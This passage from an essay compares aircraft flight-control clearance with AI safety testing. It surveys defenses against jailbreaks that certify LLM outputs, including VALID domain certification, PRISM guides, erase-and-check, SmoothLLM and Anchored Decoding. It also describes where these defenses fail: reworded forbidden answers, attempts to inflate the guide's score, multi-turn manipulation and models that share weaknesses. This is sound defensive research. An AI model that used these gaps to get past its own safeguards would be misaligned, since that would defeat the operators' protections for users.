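Varga used an optimization program to search for the worst combination instead of trying every one. Such a program starts from one combination, estimates which small changes would make the result worse, makes them, and repeats. Moving from six parameters to the full list increased the number of evaluations from 19,220 to 49,596, a factor of 2.6, and the search took about 15 hours. With six parameters, the search and the grid agreed almost completely about which conditions were safe, but with the full list, the search found many more unsafe ones.

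Gridding can miss the worst case even when engineers can afford it. Checking only the extremes works if the result rises or falls steadily as each parameter changes, but parameters can have effects that partly cancel. Imagine an aircraft whose peak angle of attack, in degrees, depends on one parameter p between 0 and 1:

20 + 8p(1 − p)

At both extremes the peak is 20 degrees, but halfway between them it is 22. If the limit is 21, engineers using gridding would clear an aircraft that exceeds it. The covering grid described earlier avoids this by leaving a margin for error between its points, but that requires a known bound on how fast the result can change. Menon and colleagues also point out that engineers can check only a few selected points in the flight envelope.

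### Searching for the worst pilot

Pilots add another kind of variation, because the aircraft's response depends on the whole sequence of their inputs. Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Computation of Worst-Case Pilot Inputs for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, searched for the sequence that would do the most harm. They used ADMIRE, a Swedish computer model of a generic single-seat fighter with an industry-standard control law. Twelve variables describe the aircraft's state, x, including its velocity, angle of attack, attitude, rotation rates and position. Two equations give its motion:

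ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t), Δ)

u(t) = g(x(t), y(t))

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the setting of the controls, Δ is the set of uncertain parameters and y is the pilot's demand. The function g is the control law, which turns that demand into movements of the control surfaces.

The analysis covered one flight condition, level flight at Mach 0.4 and 3,000 meters, and five uncertain parameters. Mass could vary by 10 percent and pitch inertia by 20 percent. The center of gravity could move 7.5 centimeters either way. The other two parameters described how strongly the elevator and the angle of attack turn the nose up or down.

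The simulated pilot could push the stick forwards, backwards and sideways. In each direction the force was either 20 or 40 newtons, and it stayed constant for one second at a time. Each second therefore had four possible pitch forces and four possible roll forces, which take four bits to encode. A five-second sequence takes 20 bits, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences. After five seconds the stick returned to neutral and the simulation ran for another five. The score was the largest angle of attack during those ten seconds. At a very large angle of attack, the pilot can lose control of the aircraft.

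Menon and colleagues searched with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modeled on evolution. It starts by simulating 50 random sequences. It then favors the highest-scoring ones, splices pairs of them together, occasionally flips a bit, and simulates the new set. After 100 rounds it has run at most 5,000 simulations, covering less than half a percent of the possible sequences.

For comparison, they tried the Clonk maneuver, a harsh test that Saab developed with pilots in simulators to find out whether its Gripen fighter was prone to loss of control. In it, the stick moves from one pitch extreme to the other each time the nose reaches its highest or lowest point, while the roll command swings the opposite way.

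| Pilot inputs | Uncertain parameters | Largest angle of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clonk maneuver | Nominal values | 16.0° |
| Clonk maneuver | Worst found by search | 28.6° |
| Worst found by search | Nominal values | 50.0° |
| The same inputs as in the row above | Worst found by a second search | 61.7° |
| Worst found by a joint search | Worst found by the same search | 69.4° |

The standard maneuver was a poor guide to the worst case. Test pilots had designed it to be aggressive, but a simple sequence of stick movements produced an angle of attack three times as large in the same aircraft. Searching inputs and parameters together also mattered. When Menon and colleagues searched for the worst inputs first and then the worst parameters, their result was almost 8 degrees lower than that of the joint search, which also found a very different stick sequence.

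Engineering intuition was unreliable too. In the fourth row, the worst position for the center of gravity was only about 1 centimeter from nominal. Moving it to the 7.5-centimeter limit, where an engineer would probably have expected trouble, reduced the angle of attack to 48.8 degrees, less than with no uncertainty at all. Menon and colleagues report that all five parameters in the joint search ended up inside their ranges, although one equals its limit to four decimal places. Gridding checks only the extremes, so it would not have tried that combination.

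The true worst case may be even higher than 69.4 degrees. The simulation stopped in the sixth second, when the aircraft left the range for which the model had aerodynamic data. The genetic algorithm may also have missed worse sequences. In their other paper, Menon and colleagues ran a similar search 25 times on an easier problem, in which the maneuver was fixed and only the five parameters varied. The search found what they regard as the true worst case in 8 of the 25 trials and came close in the other 17. A different algorithm found it every time with fewer simulations, but they say such methods still offer no guarantee of finding the worst case.

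These results support the view that aircraft and language models present a similar problem. The dangerous inputs were rare, people who knew the system well had not anticipated them, and ordinary test maneuvers gave little warning. The number of possible stick sequences also grows exponentially with time, just as the number of prompts grows with length. Each second multiplies the number of sequences by 16, so after a little over seven minutes there are about 10⁵³⁰, as many as there are 100-token prompts in the earlier example.

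### Proving a region safe and finding a failure

COFCLUO, a European research project on the clearance of a civil aircraft, divided its methods for tackling this problem into two groups according to what their results prove. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, calls them sufficient and necessary techniques.

Engineers use a sufficient method to try to prove that a whole region is safe. They first replace the full equations of the aircraft with a simpler mathematical form that allows for every parameter value in the region. They then solve a convex optimization problem, in which any locally best solution is also the best overall. If the method succeeds, it proves that every point in the region is safe, including those nobody simulated. A failure doesn't show whether the region is safe.

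The imaginary aircraft from before shows why. Let the limit now be 25 degrees. Since p and 1 − p are each at most 1, a crude sufficient method could bound the peak angle at 20 + 8 = 28 degrees. This bound is correct, but it's above the limit, so it can't show that the aircraft is safe, even though the true maximum is only 22. The engineer can then split the range in half. In the lower half p is at most 0.5, so the bound falls to 20 + 8 × 0.5 = 24, and the same holds in the upper half with 1 − p. Both bounds are below 25, so the whole range is cleared. Splitting takes more computation, and with many parameters the number of pieces can grow exponentially too.

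A search method, which COFCLUO calls a necessary technique, uses the full equations to look for a violation. If it finds one, the condition is unsafe. If it finds none, the region may still contain a violation that the search missed. The technique is called necessary because a safe region must pass every such search. In the version of the example with a limit of 21 degrees, a search that tries p = 0.5 finds a violation with one simulation.

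Both kinds of proof depend on how well the equations describe the real aircraft. CORDIS warns that a sufficient method can give a wrong answer if its simplified model isn't accurate enough. A search can also give a wrong answer if the full simulation isn't accurate enough, which is one reason manufacturers still run flight tests.

At the time of the project, Airbus mainly used gridding and Monte Carlo simulation, which draws conditions at random. It wanted either a faster way to find the worst case or a way to clear a continuous region instead of a finite set of points. The project's methods did well on a realistic benchmark, and Airbus intended to use some of them in development. It planned to gain confidence in them internally before proposing them to the authorities for official clearance. So even in civil aviation, with its short list of variables, engineers did not routinely have a proof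 that covered every point.

AI safety has the same two groups of methods. A certificate comes from a sufficient method. Red teaming, in which people attack a model at its developer's request, is a search method. Flight control engineers also use search methods, and one practical lesson their experience suggests is to search over all the variables together. For a language model, that would mean varying the user's prompt along with the developer's instructions, the sampling settings and the documents that the software fetches, because the worst prompt under one set of instructions may not be the worst under another.

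Weiser's work on the solar aircraft shows how engineers combine the methods. After the unit tests, he ran a search over 11 parameters, including altitude, speed, gust length and direction, the center of gravity and six aerodynamic quantities. The search found violations of three of his six criteria. The load factor, for example, reached 2.39 against a limit of 2. He then ran 3,000 random simulations with each of the three worst sets of aircraft parameters and another 3,000 with the nominal set. None of the 12,000 runs produced a worse result than the search had.

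Weiser chose 3,000 runs to show that a failure probability is below one in a thousand. At exactly that probability, 3,000 independent runs would have about a 5 percent chance of producing no failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A set of runs with no failures is therefore good evidence about conditions that occur at random, but it can't rule out a much rarer condition, so Weiser relied on the search for that.

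He dealt with the excessive load factor by restricting the gusts in which the aircraft may fly. Changing the control software would probably not have helped, because the violation depended on the gust and the flight condition and hardly at all on the uncertain parameters. The team had already assumed weaker gusts than the European rules for large aircraft prescribe, because the aircraft would fly only under close weather surveillance. Such restrictions greatly reduce the number of days the aircraft can fly in central Europe. The engineers were able to manage their worst case by giving up part of the envelope because they decide when the aircraft takes off.

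### American Airlines 587

On November 12, 2001, an Airbus A300-600 crashed shortly after takeoff from New York's John F. Kennedy airport, killing all 260 people aboard and five on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the official account in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004). The aircraft had flown into turbulence left by a Japan Air Lines flight that took off just before it. The first officer responded by alternately pressing the left and right rudder pedals, and the vertical stabilizer, the upright fin at the tail, broke off.

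The NTSB found that the fin had performed as designed and certified. It failed at about twice its limit load, and the rules required it to carry only 1.5 times that load. The first officer was qualified, and the airline had maintained the aircraft properly. No speed violation explains the accident. The fin failed because of the order and timing of the inputs, which the certification rules did not cover.

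A rudder turns the nose to one side, so that the air strikes the fin at an angle, called the sideslip angle. If the pilot reverses the rudder when this angle is at its largest, the forces from the rudder and the sideslip push the fin in the same direction. The nose then swings back and overshoots on the other side, and reversing the rudder again at that moment puts an even larger load on the fin. At high speed, the aircraft also takes a moment to roll after the pilot presses a pedal. The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) explains that this delay can confuse pilots and lead them to reverse the rudder repeatedly.

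The rule in force at the time required the fin to withstand a single full rudder input at speeds up to the design dive speed, but it didn't cover reversals. Even below the maneuvering speed, several large inputs in a row can damage the structure, and according to the FAA's *Maneuvering Speed Limitation Statement* (2010), so can full inputs in more than one axis at once. Many pilots believed that below this speed they could move the controls as they liked without causing damage. The manufacturer had dealt with the worst case over a set X of single inputs, while these pilots assumed that X contained every sequence.

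Two earlier incidents were warnings. In 1991, repeated rudder reversals on an Interflug aircraft near Moscow loaded the fin to 1.55 times the limit load. In 1997, eight reversals on American Airlines 903 near West Palm Beach loaded the fin to 1.53 times the limit load. Both loads exceeded the ultimate load, and the fins survived only because they were stronger than the rules required. The factor of safety wasn't chosen with such inputs in mind, so the crews survived partly by luck.

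The aircraft's design and its pilots' training made a dangerous sequence of rudder inputs more likely. The NTSB noted that the A300-600's rudder became more sensitive as airspeed rose and had the lightest pedal forces of any airliner the board evaluated. American Airlines' training encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help control roll after an upset, and a simulator exercise may have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of the effects of wake turbulence. Full rudder reversals timed to the aircraft's swing would be very rare if pilots chose their inputs at random, but a startled pilot who reacts to each swing is much more likely to produce them unintentionally.

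The FAA first changed its rules for flight manuals, which since 2010 have had to warn against rapid and large alternating inputs. But the FAA had found in a 2006 survey that many pilots didn't know to avoid reversals even after specific training, and in 2008 the crew of Air Canada 190 exceeded the limit load by 29 percent with four reversals. In 2022 the FAA therefore changed the design rule as well. The structure of a new airliner design with a powered rudder must now withstand one full pedal input followed by three full reversals. Textron and Airbus had asked for one reversal instead of three, and argued that better training would be more effective. Airbus also asked to be allowed to comply by installing a system that warns the pilot. The FAA refused because reversals happen in startling conditions, when pilots can't be relied on to react correctly to a warning.

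A pilot could make 10 or 20 full rudder reversals, but the FAA can cover nearly all of the danger with a test of three. Data from all the manufacturers in an advisory group showed that the largest sideslip angle, and therefore the load, hardly grows after the third. The FAA's guidance to manufacturers, *Rudder Control Reversal Conditions* (2022), lists acceptable ways to show compliance. The FAA expects most manufacturers to comply through control software at little or no extra cost.

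This case fits O'Connor's argument fairly well. Engineers discovered that their envelope left out a variable, worked out how the danger depended on it and added a test that covers most sequences. But the rule took effect in January 2023, more than 21 years after the crash, and it doesn't automatically apply to aircraft already in service. If an AI developer took even about two years to deal with a jailbreak, the language model would probably be obsolete before the fix arrived. The FAA could stop at three reversals only because the load levels off. AI developers would need a comparable result for text, for instance that no prompt beyond a certain length can do more harm than a shorter one, and nobody has proved one for general-purpose language models.

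### Adversaries in aviation

Aircraft sometimes receive inputs chosen to deceive a navigation system, although people who stress the difference between aircraft and language models often say that nobody is trying to make the aircraft fail. Satellite navigation receivers calculate their position from weak radio signals, and someone on the ground can broadcast stronger imitations, which is called spoofing. An aircraft that accepts the false signals may show its crew the wrong position or time, and may set off false warnings that the ground is close. Since 2023, airline crews have regularly reported spoofing near conflict zones, including parts of the Middle East and the Black Sea. The person transmitting the signals may be aiming at drones or missiles, but airliners receive them too.

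Crews can often detect spoofing by comparing the satellite position with other sources. Inertial systems measure the aircraft's own accelerations and need no outside signal. Radio beacons and air traffic controllers provide further checks. These defenses work because the spoofer controls only one of several independent sources, as long as the aircraft's computers don't let false data from that source contaminate the others. They don't require engineers to test every false signal a spoofer could send.

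Regulators also require manufacturers to consider deliberate attacks on an aircraft's electronics. Since 2020, the European certification rules for large aircraft have required manufacturers to protect equipment and networks from intentional unauthorized electronic interactions that could endanger the aircraft. Manufacturers must identify and assess the security risks and reduce them where necessary. In the United States, the FAA for years imposed similar requirements on individual aircraft models through special conditions, and in 2024 it proposed adding them to its general rules.

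So aviation does have adversaries, which weakens one of the usual objections to the comparison. But unlike the gust rule, the security rules don't give engineers a fixed range to search. Regulators require a risk assessment and protective measures, because nobody can list everything an attacker might try. AI developers do something similar when they test for jailbreaks and add defenses. When aviation faces an adversary, it relies less on the operating envelope and more on keeping the adversary away from the controls.

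### Where the comparison still breaks down

The flight control engineer still has some advantages. The pilot in the ADMIRE study could apply no more than 40 newtons to the stick, and a control surface can move only so far and so fast. Whatever the pilot demands, the physical input stays within a known range, which helps the engineer decide where to search. These limits aren't always a benefit. In the worst sequence that Menon and colleagues found, the control law commanded the rudder to move faster than it could, which may help to explain why the aircraft was so vulnerable. The length of a prompt is limited too, but that limit doesn't indicate how harmful the answer can be.

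The engineer also has equations that connect a few variables to the danger. A language model's equations are known too. Its developer has every number in it and can test the real system, while the engineer's simulation is approximate and the aircraft's mass and center of gravity are uncertain. Tests of the model are also cheap, and they don't put a pilot's life at risk. In these respects the AI tester is better off than the flight tester. But the developer doesn't have a short list of quantities that summarize what a prompt will do. In ADMIRE, by contrast, two different histories that leave the aircraft, its controller and its actuators in the same state have the same future under the same inputs. The seven minutes of stick movements therefore matter only through their effect on a limited number of variables.

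Varga's aircraft had even fewer variables that mattered for a given question. He could reduce a model with 57 state variables to between 14 and 24, depending on which control loop he examined, with no important loss. For a language model, the corresponding state is the whole text in the context window, unless someone can find a smaller set of variables that predicts harmful behavior equally well. O'Connor could be right that better instruments will eventually reveal such a set. If so, much of clearance practice would carry over to language models.

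The last difference is what people do with a dangerous input once it is found. Pilots train for years, and nearly all of them want to land safely. When Menon and colleagues find a stick sequence that makes a fighter lose control, engineers can improve the control law, and pilots can avoid the sequence in the meantime. A person who finds a jailbreak can post it for others who want to use it. Aviation does have exceptions, such as the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps in 2015, killing all 150 people aboard. He didn't need to overload the structure or find a flaw in the control law, because an aircraft that responds correctly to its pilot will also descend into a mountain if he tells it to. Redrawing the flight envelope could not have prevented the crash, and regulators responded with measures on cockpit staffing and pilots' mental health.

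## The case for bounding outputs instead of inputs

A third approach lets users type whatever they like and limits the replies the system can give. For example, a help desk program might be able to reply only with one of fifty paragraphs that its owner has approved. No prompt can make it send anything else. The owner doesn't have to examine every possible prompt, because the worst the program can do is send the worst of the fifty paragraphs in reply to the wrong question.

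A certificate is a proved upper bound on failure. If the calculation behind it never uses the prompt, the bound holds for every prompt, including those that no adversary has thought of yet. The number of prompts doesn't matter, nor does how abruptly the model's behavior changes between them. Such a calculation is hard to find for a system that generates its own answers.

### Atomic and domain certificates

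Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, found a bound on the outputs of chatbots that deal with a single subject. Companies often build such chatbots on top of a general language model, which can also write about other subjects. In one of the paper's examples, a health service's chatbot should answer medical questions but not explain how to commit tax fraud.

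They separate the answers the operator wants from a forbidden set, F. Some answers belong to neither group, such as a sentence about the color of the sky repeated several times. To decide whether an off-topic answer belongs in F, they suggest asking whether an adversary would want it and whether it could harm anyone. A love poem harms nobody, but the operator may still forbid it because writing poems for strangers uses computing time.

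Let M(y | x) be the probability that the finished system gives the answer y to the prompt x. An atomic certificate for y is a number ε_y such that

M(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x

A domain certificate is a single number ε that works for every forbidden answer:

M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every y in F

Nobody can list every answer in F, so in practice Emde and colleagues establish the domain certificate for a finite sample of forbidden answers. That certificate is the largest atomic certificate for any answer in the sample.

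An operator can choose ε by deciding how often it could tolerate a given forbidden answer. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year. With ε = 10⁻⁹, any given forbidden answer would appear on average no more than once in three years, even if every request came from an adversary.

### How VALID works

Their algorithm is called VALID, short for Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal. It combines two language models. L is large and capable, and receives the prompt in the usual way. G, the guide, is small. Its developer trains it from scratch on permitted material only, and it never receives the prompt. For each request, the software does the following:

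1. It gives the prompt x to L and samples an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. It calculates L(y | x), the probability of that answer under L, and G(y), the probability that G would write the same text without any prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) is at most kN, it sends y to the user. The operator chooses k, the allowance per token.
4. Otherwise it discards y and goes back to the first step. After T rejections it abstains.

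A large ratio means the answer is much more probable under L than under a model trained only on medical text, which suggests the answer is not about medicine.

The allowance grows with the length of the answer because the ratio does. Suppose L gives each token of an acceptable answer twice the probability that G does, and each token of an off-topic answer ten times the probability. An acceptable answer of ten tokens then has a ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while an off-topic answer of one token has a ratio of 10. A fixed limit between 10 and 1,024 would reject the acceptable answer and allow the off-topic one.

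The proof of the bound is short. Take any prompt x and any answer y, and let T be 1. If L(y | x) is greater than 2^(kN) · G(y), the software always rejects y, so M(y | x) is zero. If L(y | x) is not greater, the software accepts y whenever L produces it, so M(y | x) equals L(y | x), which is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). The same limit therefore applies in both cases. With more attempts, the system could return y on any of them, and the chance of doing so on a particular attempt is still at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Adding up the T attempts gives

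M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The prompt appears on the left but not on the right, so the bound holds for every prompt.

Suppose that k is 3, T is 5 and the forbidden answer is 20 tokens of advice on tax fraud. A guide trained on medical text might give these tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/400. Then G(y), the product of the 20 probabilities, is 400⁻²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻⁵³, and 2^(kN) is 2⁶⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. Multiplying these two numbers by T gives a bound of about 5 × 10⁻³⁴.

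Suppose an adversary finds a jailbreak under which L gives each of the 20 tokens a probability of 0.9. On its own, L would produce this exact answer about 12 percent of the time. VALID rejects it because L's probability for each token is 360 times G's, and the limit is 2³ = 8. To pass the check, the adversary needs a prompt under which L gives the tokens an average probability of no more than 8/400, or 0.02, and under such a prompt L would write the answer at most about once in 10³⁴ attempts.

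By contrast, a medical answer of the same length passes if L gives each token a probability of 0.9 and G gives each 0.2, since the ratio is 4.5 per token. Its bound is far above 1, so the certificate does not restrict it, as the operator intends.

The bound shrinks with length only if G's average token probability is below 2^(−k), and even then short answers get weak certificates. Three tokens of tax advice with the same probabilities would have a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁵. VALID is also a sufficient method in the sense used in flight clearance, since a high bound doesn't show that anyone can elicit the answer.

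### Tests on three subjects

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science, and medical questions. In the first two tests, L was a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters, and the guides had 34 million and 109 million. The off-topic samples included film reviews and an old Bible text whose language resembles Shakespeare's.

For the medical test, they used Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as L. They trained a 184-million-parameter guide on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research, and then on L's own answers to such questions. Training took about two hours on eight high-end processors. The off-topic answers came from SQuAD, a set of general reading questions, with its medical categories removed.

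They set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10 percent of the permitted answers. In all three tests, 95 percent of the off-topic answers then had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. Nobody has a useful certificate for L alone, so they compared these bounds with L's probability of giving the same answers under ordinary prompts. In the medical test, the bound was at least a million times lower than that probability for 99 percent of the off-topic answers, and about 10²⁴ times lower for the median one. An adversary could raise L's probability well above its ordinary level, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

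The domain certificate was much weaker because it depends on the worst answer in the sample. In the medical test, a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ required VALID to reject 15 percent of the permitted answers.

Raising the number of attempts, T, from 1 to 5 makes the bound five times as large, which hardly matters when the bound is 10⁻²⁰. It also roughly halved the false rejections in the medical test for k above 2. If every medical question had the same 10 percent chance of a rejection on each attempt, five attempts would have reduced the rate to 0.001 percent. The much smaller actual reduction suggests that VALID rejects almost any answer to certain questions.

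To measure how much the certificate reduces usefulness, Emde and colleagues used the PubMedQA benchmark, whose questions are answered yes, no or maybe. They counted a question as correct only if L chose the right option and VALID accepted a longer written version of the correct answer. Without a certificate, L scored 73.4 percent. The score fell to 66.7 percent with a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7 percent with one of 10⁻¹⁰.

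The method did much worse on medical exam questions from another benchmark, MMLU. It scored 37.1 percent with a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1 percent with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two benchmarks. The guide was trained on PubMedQA, and it gave many exam answers a low probability even though they were about medicine.

An operator could avoid needing a certificate by using only a small specialist model, but would give up a lot of ability. On a toy number-sorting task, a small model trained only on that task produced valid results about 60 percent of the time, compared with over 90 percent for a larger general model.

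### Better guides

Since the bound is proportional to G(y), it can only be as good as the guide. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that a guide trained from scratch on a narrow collection of text learns too little about language. They instead start with a one-billion-parameter Llama model pretrained on general text, and train it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-topic ones so that it scores the medical answers high and the others low.

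They call this approach PRISM and tried four ways of training the guide. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC worked best. PRISM-GA raises the probability the guide assigns to medical answers and lowers it for off-topic ones. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score for how well it fits the domain. They also repeated the PubMedQA benchmark with the original VALID guide.

| System | No certificate | Domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ | Domain certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ |
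|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, original test | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, repeat test | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two results for VALID differ widely, although both tests used the same guide and a Llama 3 model of the same size. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues drew their off-topic answers from a wider range of sources, including real conversations with ChatGPT. A single off-topic answer to which the guide happens to assign a high probability can force the operator to choose a much stricter k.

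A further test used conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chats between people and 25 language models. Given a random medical answer and a random non-medical one, VALID would give the medical answer the better score about 97 percent of the time. Yet it had to reject more than half of the medical answers before its domain certificate fell below 1. A classifier that is nearly always right can still provide a poor certificate, because the certificate depends on its worst mistake.

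### One answer or all of them

An atomic certificate limits the probability of one exact sequence of tokens, but an adversary who wants advice on tax fraud can use any wording of it. If 40 words of the advice each have one good synonym, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², ways to write it. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ on each, the bounds add up to about 110, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The operator's figure of one forbidden answer in three years has the same problem, because it applied to a single text.

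Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total. Their theorem does show what a useful total would require. For forbidden answers of exactly N tokens, adding up the bounds gives

2^(kN) · T · G(F_N)

where G(F_N) is the probability that G, writing without a prompt, produces any forbidden answer of that length. With k = 3 and N = 100, the first factor is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The guide's chance of writing something forbidden would have to be below about 10⁻⁹¹ before the total said anything, and no amount of sampling from G could confirm such a figure. The allowance per token, which VALID needs in order to accept long answers, is what makes this factor so large.

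*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the total probability of a harmful answer, but only for one prompt at a time. Even then, calculating it exactly is generally impossible, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, since a model with safety training so rarely produces harmful answers. The paper's method therefore steers the model towards harmful answers to find a better lower bound. A guarantee against a determined adversary would need to cover every harmful answer to every prompt, whereas VALID covers every prompt for only one answer.

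Relying on a finite sample of forbidden answers is also a serious limitation. A filter that blocked only the answers in the sample would have a domain certificate of zero for them, yet it would let through the same advice in other words. The certificate is therefore informative only if the sample represents forbidden answers that the developers haven't collected. Whether it does is a statistical question that the theorem doesn't cover.

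The proof works for any score that depends only on the answer, so PRISM-BC's classifier can provide atomic certificates just as a language model can. But the classifier's scores can add up to any amount over all possible answers, whereas a language model's probabilities add up to at most 1. So although PRISM-BC has the best benchmark results, its scores offer no obvious way to bound the total probability of forbidden answers.

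### Context and harm

VALID can't check whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax-advice chatbot that replies "Once a year", which is a sensible answer to how often a tax report is due but terrible advice on how often to shower. The guide gives both replies the same score because their text is identical. A developer can reduce the problem by training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, but the operator then depends on L to keep doing so under attack.

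An answer can also stay on topic and be unsafe. A medical chatbot could recommend a fatal dose in ordinary medical language. Emde and colleagues accept that a guide with little understanding often can't distinguish sentences that look similar but mean opposite things, so VALID probably can't align a model, only stop it from discussing other subjects.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by reversing the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and having a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. The original VALID guide scored the true answer better than the false one in about 80 percent of random pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A small Llama model with no special training reached 84 percent, and PRISM-BC reached 92 percent. Even PRISM-BC would let through a good deal of medical misinformation, all of which would count as on topic.

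The prompt can also influence G indirectly, because L's output goes to the guide. An adversary may try to get L to include text that raises the guide's score. The theorem still holds for the resulting answer, but G(y) may be larger than the developers expected. Emde and colleagues consider such an attack difficult because the adversary learns only whether an answer passed, and a guide that has never processed the forbidden material is very unlikely to give it a high probability.

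A checker that reads the prompt as well as the answer could reject "once a year" as advice about showers, but an adversary can choose prompts to mislead it. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a classifier of this kind, which sorts each pair of prompt and answer into categories such as violence or safe. The paper defines the risk it controls by the classifier's own verdicts, so harm that the classifier overlooks doesn't count. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies such a checker statistically, but warns that its bound doesn't cover adversaries who adapt to the defense.

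### Certificates around a single prompt

VALID works as well as it does because medical answers and tax advice use different words. A general assistant has to write about chemistry, law, medicine and crime fiction, and many of its permitted answers share their vocabulary with forbidden ones. To let the permitted answers through, the guide would have to assign them probabilities close to L's, so it would have to contain nearly as much knowledge as L. Such a guide would probably also assign fairly high probabilities to harmful answers on the same subjects, which would raise the bound.

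Some certificates don't require a narrow subject. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to protect a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe from an adversary who hides a harmful request by adding text to it. The method, erase-and-check, makes shortened versions of the prompt by deleting tokens, applies the filter to each of them and to the full prompt, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

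Suppose the filter recognizes a particular harmful request, and an adversary adds up to 20 tokens to the end. If the software runs the filter on every version of the prompt with up to 20 tokens deleted from the end, one of those versions is the original request. The filter recognizes it, so the software rejects the prompt, whatever the added tokens were. The adversary can't defeat this certificate by searching longer for the right tokens.

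The method takes much more computation when the additions can be anywhere. For additions at the end, the software needs 21 checks, but trying every way of deleting up to three tokens from anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes 166,751 checks. Kumar and colleagues name running time as the main limitation. Accuracy on safe prompts also falls as the number of deletions grows, because the filter could wrongly flag any of the extra versions. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of versions and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject about 19 percent of harmless prompts. So usefulness falls as the certificate gets stronger, as it does with VALID.

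The certificate also covers a request that the adversary has reworded only if the filter recognizes the new wording. The equivalent in flight testing would be to clear a small box around each tested condition and leave the space between the boxes unexamined. Emde and colleagues contrast their method, VALID, with this one because VALID's bound applies to all prompts.

SmoothLLM, another defense with a certificate, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. The original certificate holds only if an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters are changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack usually fails, and calculates a probabilistic bound from data. This assumption is more believable, but the bound still depends on how fragile attacks are. The paper treats attacks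 that unfold over a conversation as a separate threat, and cites research in which psychological manipulation across several turns raised success rates by up to 32 percentage points.

### Staying close to a safer model

Another possibility for a general assistant is to compare it with a safer model that does receive the prompt. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use this idea to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted books. Their safe model has learned only from text in the public domain or under open licenses. A more capable, risky model may have memorized protected books. If p is the finished system and p_s the safe model, they require

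D(p(· | x) ‖ p_s(· | x)) ≤ K for every prompt x

D measures how far the system's distribution of answers departs from the safe model's. The main choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p(y | x) / p_s(y | x)) over the answers the system gives. K is a budget that the operator chooses.

The software uses this budget one token at a time. At each step it mixes the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the capable model as the budget for that token allows. When the two models' probabilities are similar, it uses little of the budget and saves the rest for later tokens. It also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like text the risky model has memorized, because copying tends to begin early in an answer.

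He and colleagues combined a safe 1.8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. They looked for settings that removed at least 75 percent of the difference in copying between the two models. At the best such setting, the combined model got 53 percent of factual claims right in short biographies, compared with 9 percent for the safe model alone, and was only about 1.1 times slower than the large model.

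An average divergence is a weak guarantee against rare events. If the safe model gives an event probability q, the system's probability of that event can be as high as about

(K + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

With a budget of 1 per token for 200 tokens, K is 200. A protected passage of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1/1,000 under the safe model, has q = 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. The formula still allows the system to copy it almost 15 percent of the time. If K instead limited the largest value of the log ratio, the probability of copying the passage would be at most e²⁰⁰ · 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵¹³. He et al. also built a version with this stricter measure. It balanced fluency and copying better than their main version did, but balanced factual accuracy and copying less well.

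Both versions guarantee only that the system stays close to the safe model. The safe model receives the prompt, so the prompt can change its behavior. A model that was not trained on a protected book may still repeat a passage that the user pastes in. It could also produce harmful material if the prompt supplied enough of the knowledge it lacked. VALID avoids this dependence because its guide doesn't receive the prompt, but this also means that the guide can't evaluate an answer in context.

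*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines several models without requiring the developer to know which one is safe. The method samples an answer from one model at random and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the answer is under the others. It abstains if no answer is accepted within a fixed number of rounds. The method is meant to keep risk comparable to that of the safest few models in the group. The operator can lower the risk by trusting fewer models or allowing fewer rounds, but the system then abstains more often. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the method as too fragile and impractical to deploy, and proposes a version that never abstains but still has a proven upper limit on risk.

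That paper assumes that the safe models in the group outnumber the unsafe ones. But whether a model is safe can depend on the prompt, and models trained on much of the same text may share weaknesses. If an adversary finds a prompt that works on most of the group, the models will agree on a harmful answer.

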